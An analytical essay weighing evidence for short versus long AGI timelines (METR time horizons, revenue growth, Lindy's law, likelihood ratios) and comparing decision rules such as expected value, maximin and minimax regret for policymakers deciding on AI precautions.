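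The January author thinks people with short timelines rely on stories such as *AI 2027*, whose coherence readers mistake for evidence. In the author's view, they also build models from assumptions they chose, much as local politicians adjust passenger forecasts until a new railway looks worth building. And they use evidence for one claim to support another, for example by treating progress in programming, where a computer can check the answers, as progress in everything.

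A reader agreed that the case for short timelines had not met a high burden of proof, but saw no reason to impose one, since benchmarks are evidence, even if weak. The author answered that without a minimum standard, creationists could call the existence of life limited evidence for a designer. But a likelihood ratio already deals with that example. Complex life would exist whether evolution or a designer had produced it, so its existence hardly favours either. We can test trends in AI the same way, by asking how much more probable they are if AGI is near than if it is far away. The author's complaint about progress in programming is a good reason to expect a modest ratio.

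### What the trends measure

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

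Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the system's time horizon at 50% success, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the system succeeds at least 90% of the time only on tasks that take a person no more than 1 hour 47 minutes. A 16-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a manager could safely leave two days' work to the system.

In May 2026 Schubert reported that the time horizon was doubling about every three months. One of his readers, Josh Thorsteinson, took METR's figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and calculated that a working month of 160 hours was 3.3 doublings away, or about ten months at that rate.

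The result also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that, by the end of 2026, AIs will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale to compare systems tested on different ones. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. The points have no natural meaning, and nobody knows what score an AGI would get.

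The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced it by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models. But a freelance project usually has a clear brief and a definite end, which many jobs lack.

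Revenue doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in the spring of 2026, and by one report it was approaching $45 billion in early May. Schubert thinks it would be odd for a cautious person to assume that all these customers are wrong about the value of what they buy. That is a fair reply to people who dismiss the growth as hype, but it doesn't show that the product is becoming general. Craig Green, another of Schubert's readers, thinks systems like today's could drive a lot of economic growth even if progress towards AGI stalled.

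### Can anyone learn from the time-horizon graph?

Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of short timelines, replied to Schubert with a list of objections to METR's graph. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis call it "misguided" to use the graph to predict what future AI will do. Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, thinks the method has so many compounding errors that "the proper update is zero."

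METR's tasks are unusually well defined, and some of its researchers agree that this is an important limitation. METR partly addressed it in its original 2025 paper on time horizons by scoring each task for messiness. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks, but they were improving at a similar rate on those and the less messy ones.

Another reader of Schubert's essay pointed out that other organisations had found a doubling time of about four months, using different tasks and different people for comparison. Bouchard answered that a study which copies METR's method may copy its faults. In one of these studies, for example, the researchers put all the information the AI needed into its instructions, which employers seldom do. The new studies make it unlikely that the growth comes from METR's choice of tasks, but they can't rule out a weakness that all the studies share.

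Even so, it is hard to defend not updating on the graph at all, because that would mean the graph was equally probable whether AGI was near or far away. If AGI is going to arrive within ten years, AI almost has to become able to do longer tasks in the meantime. If AGI is much further off, AI might still improve in this way, or it might get stuck. The graph is therefore at least slight evidence for the shorter timeline.

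*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 post on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that extending lines on graphs does not justify expecting AGI before 2030. In 2026 its author added, "It looks like I was wrong!" The original argument may have been better than this admission suggests, because a trend can continue for another year without coming anywhere near AGI.

### Every one of these trends has to slow down

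Bouchard mainly objects that people extend the revenue trend without explaining what causes it. A driver who steps on the accelerator does not conclude that the car will eventually exceed the speed of light. Bouchard quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that anyone who predicts a trend without a good account of its cause is saying "a wizard did it."

The arithmetic supports this objection. Anthropic's revenue grew 300-fold in three years. Another three years at that rate would take it from $30 billion to $9 trillion, and three more to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the output of the world economy. Everyone therefore expects the growth to slow dramatically, including people who think AGI is very close. They disagree about whether it will slow before or after AI can do most human work, and Schubert's rule about the burden of proof doesn't settle that.

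A reader posting as JoshYou suggested looking at how growth usually slows. Among fast-growing software companies, the growth rate tends to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. Suppose Anthropic's revenue starts at $45 billion in May 2026 and first doubles in three months. After ten years, it reaches about $8 trillion if each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the one before, or about $1.8 trillion if each takes twice as long.

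The larger figure is about 7% of today's world output and would be hard to explain unless AI were doing a great deal of the world's work. The smaller is roughly twice the revenue of today's largest company, which is enormous but would not amount to an industrial revolution. Both figures are based on an ordinary slowdown, so a forecaster has to explain why one is more likely than the other.

*Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue between two LessWrong writers, Tsvi and Abram, contains a partial explanation for the growth in abilities. Abram gave about a 50% chance that AI able to improve itself without limit would arrive by 2029. He began with a simple trend. GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary school child in 2018, GPT-4 was like an undergraduate in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus was like a graduate student a year later. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress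 stopped just as it reached human level.

Tsvi replied that it would not be odd at all. These systems learned from text that people had written, so they might well get stuck somewhere in the human range. Abram accepted that this defeated his argument as he had stated it, and offered a better one, based on how companies had changed their training methods:

- A system that only learns to predict text can do, at best, what people have written a lot about.
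- From 2022, companies also trained systems on people's ratings of their answers. This raised the limit to what people can recognise as good.
- From 2024, they rewarded systems for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. On such problems, human ability no longer sets the limit.

Abram expects researchers who made two such changes in a few years to make more. His account provides much of the cause that Bouchard demands, but it predicts the fastest progress where work is easy to check, which is what Redwood Research describes. It therefore supports forecasts about programming and mathematics better than forecasts about running a hospital. The rise in the Remote Labor Index is the best sign that progress is spreading to work that a computer can't easily check.

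### What should someone assume who has no explanation?

Scott Alexander also puts the burden on people who expect the trend to stop. In his Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), he grants that all exponential growth eventually levels off, but points out that people often predict the levelling too early. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates would flatten out, and energy forecasters kept predicting that solar power would stop accelerating. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted a levelling curve to METR's data, and the next AI model released was well above it.

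Alexander picked these cases because they make his point, but some trends do end. He gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h.

He asks sceptics either to present a model of AI progress or to explain why they reject the default for someone who has none. That default is Lindy's law, according to which a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In its simplest form, the chance that a trend which has lasted n years will last at least m more is:

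P(at least m more years) = n / (n + m)

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The formula gives it an even chance of lasting another seven years, and a 22% chance of ending within two.

This is Davidson's formula for the wait for AGI, with b set to zero, so a sceptic can use it too. After seventy years without AGI, it gives an 88% chance of at least ten more. The two results don't conflict, because AI could improve for ten years without becoming AGI. But an optimist will choose to apply the law to the progress, and a sceptic to the wait.

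The optimist also has to decide when the trend began:

| Trend | Age at the end of 2026 | Chance of five more years | Chance of ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks improving quickly, since 2012 | 14 years | 74% | 58% |
| Alexander's era, since 2019 | 7 years | 58% | 41% |
| The recent rise in Epoch's index, since late 2024 | about 2 years | 29% | 17% |

The steepest trends tend to be the youngest, so Lindy's law gives them the least support. Someone who extends the growth of the past two years for another ten can't appeal to the law. It also depends on our observing the trend at a random moment, but people usually start discussing a trend when it is most striking. Lindy's law does count against a sceptic who is sure, without giving a reason, that progress will stop next year.

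### How much evidence does a large change of mind require?

Another LessWrong exchange began with Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. One participant, Eli, thought that in 1995 the burden of proof would have been on whoever expected the law to fail. A sceptic replied that the rough point where it must end was already known from physics, because a transistor can't be smaller than an atom. The sceptic then argued in terms of probability that nearly everyone should have had a very broad timeline ten or twenty years ago, and asked what people who are now confident that AGI will arrive soon had seen since then to eliminate most of the later dates.

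The sceptic's example was someone who gives an 80% chance that AGI is more than 15 years away, and five years later gives an even chance that it will arrive within ten. If the first estimate dates from the end of 2021 and the second from the end of 2026, both are about whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2036. The odds of arrival by then have risen from 1:4 to 1:1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 4.

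That leaves out the five years in which AGI did not arrive. If the original 20% included 5% for those years, 15% remains to weigh against the 80%, and the ratio has to be 5.3. If the 20% was spread evenly over the 15 years, the ratio has to be 6.

The sceptic had changed too, from less than 2% for AGI within five or ten years to about 5%. That takes a ratio of at least 2.6. The table shows what happens if each person uses the other's ratio:

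| | Starting at 2% | Starting at 16% (15 of the remaining 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of 2.6 | 5% | 33% |
| Likelihood ratio of 5.3 | 10% | 50% |

The two sides differ by a factor of two on the strength of the evidence and by a factor of nine on the odds they started from. Most of the gap between 5% and 50% therefore comes from their starting odds rather than from recent trends. The sceptic's question is a good one, but answering it fully would not resolve most of the disagreement.

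Eli's case for a ratio of 5.3 was that AI agents can already do almost all the mental work people do, weighted by the time people spend on it, or are a few doublings of METR's time horizon away from doing so. The sceptic thinks skill at technical tasks has turned out to have surprisingly little to do with general intelligence. So although they agree about what AI can do, they disagree about how likely those abilities would be if AGI were far off.

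Suppose that, as seen from 2021, AI as capable as today's had a 40% chance of existing by now if AGI was going to arrive by 2036. For the ratio to be 5.3, that chance must have been only 7.5% if AGI was going to take longer. Someone who thinks that AI this capable could easily have come without AGI might put the second chance at 25% instead. The ratio is then 1.6, and the person who started at 16% moves only to 23%.

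Checking old forecasts helps here because people can't then claim that they expected everything. In 2022, for example, superforecasters thought it very unlikely that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Anyone who agreed with them can't now say that such results were always likely even if AGI was far off. But the surprises in mathematics, programming and freelance work are probably not independent, so multiplying a separate likelihood ratio for each would overstate the combined evidence.

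A combined ratio between 4 and 6 seems defensible to me on this evidence. It would justify the change of mind in the sceptic's example. It wouldn't bring someone who started at 3%, the cautious figure from other ambitious technologies, to even odds, because that takes a ratio of 32.

### Is an essential ingredient still missing?

Sceptics often name something AI lacks to explain how it can be so capable without AGI being near. Kokotajlo's two conditions imply that this explanation matters if AGI needs the missing ability and researchers are unlikely to find a way to build it soon.

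Later results have weakened several claims of this kind from 2025. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post from that April, cited the near-zero scores of AI systems on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people can solve without training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored above 50% that December. A reader of the dialogue between Tsvi and Abram thought its strongest sceptical argument should have been that language models are very bad at acting on their own. Agents now complete two-fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard.

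Abram had noticed that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, it usually made a basic logical error, and that in newer versions the errors only became harder to spot. In November 2026 Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof shows that AI can contribute to mathematics that is in no textbook, but not that it can do such work alone.

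Other claims are still open. Tsvi argues that a strong mind needs many ideas about how to learn, and that evolution found them through an immense search while researchers have found only a few. He says a child works out on its own what a chair is and later attaches the word to it, whereas language models mostly copy concepts that people already have. He adds that the models need far more data than people do.

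Abram's best reply about data was the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. With some design changes and repeated passes over the same text, these models have matched GPT-2. This shows that companies train on so much data partly by choice, since they had a whole internet available and little reason to use less. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Abram compares it to a middle-school pupil, so matching it falls far short of learning a profession as efficiently as a person does.

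Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, is now one of the most common candidates. It is close to the memory ability on which Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at zero. In May 2026 a reader of Schubert's essay argued that AI can't fully automate factories without continual learning, because production methods keep changing, and that nobody yet knew how to achieve it.

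Kokotajlo told the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that there was perhaps a 30 or 40% chance that present methods would stop producing progress over the next few years for a reason like this. In that case, he thought, the money going into research would probably produce a breakthrough within about a decade. A critic asked why the breakthrough should come by 2035 and not in 2070, and called the date a gut feeling.

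The critic is right about the date of a breakthrough, but the date has a limited effect on the forecast. Suppose there is a 35% chance that present methods stall, and a 70% chance of AGI within ten years if they don't. If a breakthrough would still bring AGI within ten years in half of the stalled cases, the overall chance is 63%. If it would do so in only one in twenty, the chance is still 47%. Even at that lower rate, the critic has to show that the chance of a stall is above 92% to bring the forecast below 10%, which takes more than doubts about when a breakthrough would come.

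When Tsvi and Abram first debated, an audience member named Mateusz made a more general argument. Abram suggests a way around each shortcoming Tsvi names, but Mateusz argued that Abram should expect further shortcomings that nobody has thought of. Abram replied that researchers can try again each time they fail. He also thinks AI needs only the abilities that matter for AI research, because it could then help remove the remaining obstacles.

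Trying again makes eventual success more likely, but each attempt takes time, so this reply supports the claim that AGI will come more than the claim that it will come by 2029. The point about research is stronger. The sceptic in the LessWrong exchange answered that AI would speed up a kind of research that has not produced the necessary ideas, and perhaps only its less important parts. The sceptic expected a speed-up of 1.5 or 2 times. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, likewise denies that automating AI research would be enough to produce superintelligence.

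### Where informed opinion stands at the end of 2026

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

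Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

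If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it made research progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is strong evidence against the view that AI was useless for research. But it is also within the range of 1.5 to 2 that the LessWrong sceptic expected with AGI still far away, so it does little to settle whether AGI is near. A speed-up of five or ten times would do much more to settle that question.

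Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. An evaluator with inside access is still a much better source than the company alone. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed with the company on one important point, because it thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

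Some people inside the industry have gone further. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he now reluctantly believes AI research will be automated end to end. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project also changed their view sharply with their 2027 forecast, which assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Until 10 November, even the group member with the earliest forecast gave only an even chance that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. The group's main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Anyone who has already accounted for METR's findings should therefore be careful about counting this forecast as additional evidence.

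Economists expect much less. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that Schubert discusses, they projected that even if AI outperforms the best people at research, programming and leadership by 2030 and can do nearly all physical tasks, the economy would grow by only 3.5% a year by 2050, with 55% of adults in the labour force, compared with 61% today. AI experts in the survey expected larger effects, but also thought most people would still be working.

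Schubert gives these answers less weight than the trends because he suspects the economists had not thought much about AI and growth. Kevin Kuruc, one of his readers, doubts this, since the economists seem to have been chosen because they study the subject. Kuruc also thinks 3.5% could be double the growth the economists would expect without AI. Another reader, Jacob Peacock, points out that even the Covid pandemic lowered labour force participation by only about three percentage points, so a fall of six would be large.

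The survey asked economists what would happen if AI progressed rapidly. Their answers don't show how likely they think rapid progress is, so the survey is weaker evidence for long AGI timelines than it looks. Someone can expect AGI in 2030 and growth of 3.5% a year afterwards. An economy growing at that rate takes twenty years to double, which is nothing like the industrial revolution's break with the past. If the economists are right, AGI could arrive on the earliest of these dates without being transformative. A forecaster who expects transformative AI has to explain why the economists are wrong, and time horizons and test scores help little with that.

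## How should policymakers decide when the two sides start from different defaults?

Economists and AI forecasters will probably still disagree when governments set their next budgets. For each measure, a minister only needs to know whether the probability of transformative AI is high enough to justify the cost, not which side is right.

Suppose that transformative AI would do an average of L in damage if it arrived within ten years and the country had not prepared. This average allows for the chance that it would do no harm. A measure costs C whether or not AI arrives, and would prevent a share r of the damage. If p is the probability of arrival, the measure prevents p × r × L of damage on average, so it is worth taking when:

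p > C / (rL)

Suppose the damage L is 100, and two separate measures would each prevent a fifth of it. The first costs 1, so it is worth taking if p is above 5%. The second costs 0.2, so it is worth taking if p is above 1%. The minister has two advisers, Nora, who puts p at 3%, and Omar, who puts it at 50%. Both would advise the minister to take the second measure, but only Omar would recommend the first.

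Nora would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 32 to reach even odds, but only 1.7 to support the more expensive measure. Omar would drop that measure only if he saw evidence against early arrival with a ratio of 19. Neither measure depends on whether p is above 50%, so people who argue about who must prove that AI will probably arrive within ten years are arguing about the wrong number.

The minister may not know which adviser to trust. If she uses a weighted average of their estimates, the more expensive measure is worth taking as long as Omar's estimate gets more than about 4% of the weight. Averaging this way gives a lot of influence to anyone willing to name a high number, so she should ask how Omar arrived at his.

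### What if nobody trusts the probabilities?

The economist Frank Knight pointed out in 1921 that people can sometimes list what might happen without being able to say how likely any of it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks what regulators should do in that situation. If they can at least agree on a range of possible benefits, they can compare the cost with the benefit at each end. For example, a rule that costs $100 million and brings between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits is worth having, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

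If everyone accepts that p is between 3% and 50%, each of the minister's measures would prevent between 0.6 and 10 of damage on average. The measure costing 0.2 would prevent more damage than it costs at both ends of the range, but the one costing 1 would do so only at the upper end, so this method can't settle whether to adopt it.

Governments often turn to the precautionary principle instead. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, when damage could be serious or irreversible, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures because they lack full scientific certainty. Nora can accept this and still reject the measure costing 1, because she doesn't think it is cost-effective. A 1998 meeting of scientists, officials and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, adopted a stronger version, which puts the burden of proof on anyone proposing an activity that might harm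 health or the environment.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the principle leads "in no direction at all", because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Requiring AI companies to prove that a system is safe before training it might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a medicine that would have saved many lives. Regulators would then have to prove that their own rule was safe. Dare and Kingsbury's ladder was an easier case because only one of the possible mistakes was serious.

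Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems helpful because people notice only some of the risks. For instance, they mind a loss from the status quo more than a missed gain. In the timelines debate, though, people disagree about what the status quo is. Some think it is an ordinary economy, which AI might disrupt, while others think it is rapid progress in AI, which a regulator might disrupt. The principle doesn't help policymakers choose between these defaults.

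Another rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the minister takes the measure costing 1, the worst outcome is a loss of 81 (80 in remaining damage plus the cost). If she does nothing, the worst outcome is a loss of 100. Under maximin, she should therefore take the measure, and should do so at any cost below 20, however improbable the danger.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein discusses, would use maximin only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and face a realistic threat whose worst outcome they could hardly accept. Anyone who expects AI to cure diseases will say they care a great deal about the gains. People also need at least a rough idea of a threat's probability to decide whether it is realistic, and Nora and Omar disagree about that probability.

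Minimax regret takes missed gains into account. Regret is how much worse things turn out than they would have under the best choice, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the minister takes the measure costing 1 and AI doesn't arrive, her regret is 1. If she does nothing and AI arrives, her regret is 19, so under this rule she should take the measure. The table adds a third measure, which costs 12 and also prevents a fifth of the damage.

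| Rule | Costs 0.2 | Costs 1 | Costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with Nora's 3% | Take | Reject | Reject |
| Expected value, with Omar's 50% | Take | Take | Reject |
| Maximin | Take | Take | Take |
| Minimax regret | Take | Take | Reject |

Minimax regret gives the same answers as Omar. When the choice is between taking one measure and doing nothing, it favours any measure that costs less than half of what it would save, as expected value does when p is 50%. A minister who adopts minimax regret because she distrusts probabilities is therefore in effect siding with Omar.

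Her answer can also change because of an option she doesn't choose. If her only options are the measure costing 12 and doing nothing, the largest regret is 12 for the measure and 8 for doing nothing, so she does nothing. Suppose someone then proposes a drastic programme that costs 40 and prevents 80% of the damage. The largest regret is now 40 for doing nothing, 32 for the measure and 40 for the drastic programme, so she should take the measure, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

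### When is it sensible to wait?

Sunstein quotes US government guidance suggesting that an agency short of data might defer its decision, but warning that delay has costs too. He adds that the agency often can't calculate those costs, because doing so requires the same information it lacks.

Suppose officials could develop a test that gives a warning 60% of the time if transformative AI will arrive within the ten years, and 10% of the time if it won't. After a warning, Nora's estimate would rise from 3% to 16%, and she would support the measure costing 1. Without a warning, her estimate would fall to 1.4%. If the measure will work just as well later, she should prefer to wait for the result and be willing to pay up to about 0.25 for the test.

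Omar's estimate would move to 86% or 31%, depending on the test result. He would support the measure either way, so for him waiting only risks making it less effective. But the test would still help him decide about a measure costing 8, which is justified only if the probability is above 40%, and he should be willing to pay up to 1.2 for that help. The two advisers disagree about whether to wait, but they agree that somebody should develop the test.

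Someone who asks for more time should therefore be able to say what result would change their mind. Waiting to see whether AI arrives is much less informative, as the example of Ruth and Sam showed. Ord also doubts that the uncertainty will clear up before the changes are under way, when only the crudest responses will still be available.

### Does a 1% chance justify precautions?

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, tries to show that people can support precautions without expecting AI to arrive soon. His argument is about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people:

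1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, and reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance that this happens within five years.
2. We can't be confident that humanity would survive it for long.
3. We should not neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or of losing control over our future.
4. Therefore, the risk from AI calls for urgent research and precautions.

Chappell asks critics which premise they reject. His first premise puts the burden of proof on anyone confident enough to give a probability below 1%. But which policies his conclusion justifies depends on what they cost. At 1%, only the minister's cheaper measure breaks even. The argument supports research and modest precautions much better than it supports costly restrictions.

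One of Chappell's readers, an AI researcher, gives superintelligence much less than a 1% chance of arriving in any particular decade. The reader thinks progress in today's language models is no evidence that superintelligence is near, because they lack abilities it would need, such as noticing what they can't do and learning it efficiently. Chappell replies that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in some decades than others, especially those in which AI has just made surprising progress and a fair number of experts think superintelligence could come soon.

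The reader replies with the example of Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer in 1843. Computing must have seemed to be advancing very fast then, yet the first general-purpose electronic computer took another hundred years. Chappell accepts that Lovelace could have been about 99% sure of hitting an obstacle soon, but says she could still have thought rapid progress more likely in her time than in an average decade. He then asks whether a historian looking back on all of computer science would rank the present among its hundred greatest periods of breakthrough, and thinks it would be incredible to deny that they would.

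The reader thinks the whole question is whether present technology is relevant to superintelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is, and a 20% chance of superintelligence within ten years if so. The overall chance of superintelligence within ten years is then at least 1%. To put it well below 1%, the reader has to be much more than 95% sure that present technology is irrelevant, or think that even relevant technology would take a long time to produce superintelligence. Researchers disagree so much about what language models lack that it is hard to justify being that sure of irrelevance.

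The reader's stronger objection is that safety research today may have almost no effect on superintelligence, because nobody knows how it would work. In the formula, that would make r small. If the cheaper measure prevented 0.2% of the damage instead of 20%, its threshold would rise from 1% to 100%, and even Omar would reject it. People who want money for precautions therefore have to show that the precautions would work, however soon they expect AI to arrive.

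If the stakes are high enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify a large expense. Another of Chappell's readers puts the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 800 lives. A measure that removed a fifth of the risk would save an expected 160 lives, worth $1.6 billion at $10 million per life. Counting everyone who might live in the future as well could justify almost any sum.

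*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal punishment justifies believing in God. When probabilities are this small, nobody can tell whether a measure would lower the risk or raise it, so the huge stakes are as much a reason to reject the measure as to adopt it. Chappell's argument doesn't depend on such small probabilities, because people routinely insure against dangers with a probability of 1% or less.

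Someone who acts on a 1% chance should expect a false alarm 99 times in 100. Emergency room doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks because a patient may die if they miss a real one. But a false alarm in a hospital usually means some tests and a few hours, while a false alarm about a technology can do much more harm. Kapoor and Narayanan give an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, fearing that it would help criminals. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Few officials could have estimated the harm of keeping the restrictions, because the industries that depended on encryption hardly existed yet.

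### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from the number of small ones and the physics of impacts. Forecasters of AI-caused extinction have neither similar cases nor a reliable theory, so they rely on judgment, and their answers vary widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

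Track records can't show which of these forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, because the two disagree only about very improbable events and the exaggeration barely worsens the second one's score on each. The number of forecasts needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the lowest probability the second forecaster will report.

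This is a strong objection to relying on the difference between 1% and one in a million, but it has much less force against Nora and Omar. If events that Omar thinks are 50% likely really happen 3% of the time, about ten comparable questions would usually be enough to show that his estimates are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful if forecasters define the outcome well. Their criticism therefore applies more to estimates of how much damage AI would do than to estimates of when it will arrive.

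They also make a political argument about the burden of proof. In a liberal democracy, they say, the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Anyone who calls for restrictions on AI because of a high estimate must therefore justify that estimate, while people who oppose the restrictions don't have to justify a low one. This argument is a reason to count lost freedom as part of C, but it isn't evidence that p is low.

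A reader of their essay replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, but if nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to see how they know this. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander describes the related mistake of concluding that "it'll be fine" because we have no idea what will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor don't go that far, since they want governments to prepare in other ways. But a government that rejects the measure costing 1 is still acting as if p were below 5%, unless it thinks the measure would cost more or achieve less than its supporters claim.

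The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that people have no precise model of nuclear war either. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 below 16% and another quarter put it above 40%, yet governments still plan for it. The paper also recalls March 2020, when some commentators extended the curve of Covid cases and others answered that most alarming scenarios don't come true. Covid illustrates how much harm can come from treating an unproven danger as if it didn't exist, but it doesn't show that alarms are usually right. The AI Futures Project chose the example knowing how it turned out, and it also mentions a 1910 scare over Halley's Comet that came to nothing.

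In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts for more than one number. He imagines a six-sided die with only three faces seen so far, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, and at most four do. He calls the lower figure (1/6) belief, which is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the higher figure (4/6) plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. He calls the gap between them ignorance.

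Two experts could both say that the chance of a catastrophe is 25% and mean very different things. One has enough evidence to be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't. The other is 0.1% certain that it will happen, 0.3% certain that it won't, and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. In both cases, the evidence for a catastrophe is a third as strong as the evidence against it, but the second expert has hardly any evidence. A minister advised by the second expert would have much more reason to pay for research before committing to anything expensive.

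Lohn's method shows that someone who presumes AI is safe counts all the ignorance as if it were evidence of safety and acts on the 0.1%, while someone who presumes it is dangerous counts the ignorance as if it were evidence of danger and acts on the 99.7%. The minister can then see that neither adviser's default has reduced the ignorance, though she still has to decide how to treat it.

### What can both sides support?

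In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that policymakers can simply compromise between the two views. Allowing only a few companies to build powerful AI may make a superintelligence easier to contain, but it will also concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same systems. Encouraging open models that anyone can download lets more people defend themselves against ordinary misuse, but it would make a dangerous system harder to control.

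Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They recommend resilience, by which they mean preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. Hospitals and power companies can find and fix weaknesses in their software, for example, and firms that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. These precautions also protect against criminals and terrorists who don't use AI.

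Side benefits like these lower the threshold. If a measure brings a benefit B whether or not transformative AI arrives, it is worth taking when:

p > (C − B) / (rL)

With a side benefit of 0.6, the measure costing 1 needs a probability of only 2%, and Nora supports it. If the side benefit B is larger than the cost C, even someone who thinks transformative AI is impossible should support the measure. Harmful side effects raise the required probability. If the measure instead did 2 of damage to competition, it would need a probability of 15%.

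Resilience also has weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it requires many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly, and that restricting a few companies is politically easier. They argue that restrictions would gain only a few months, because open models soon match the leading ones. But a few months could be valuable if defenders use them to fix their systems. The AI Futures Project also doubts that governments respond faster when a technology is more widely spread, and points out that sanctions are easier to enforce through a few large banks than across thousands of cryptocurrencies.

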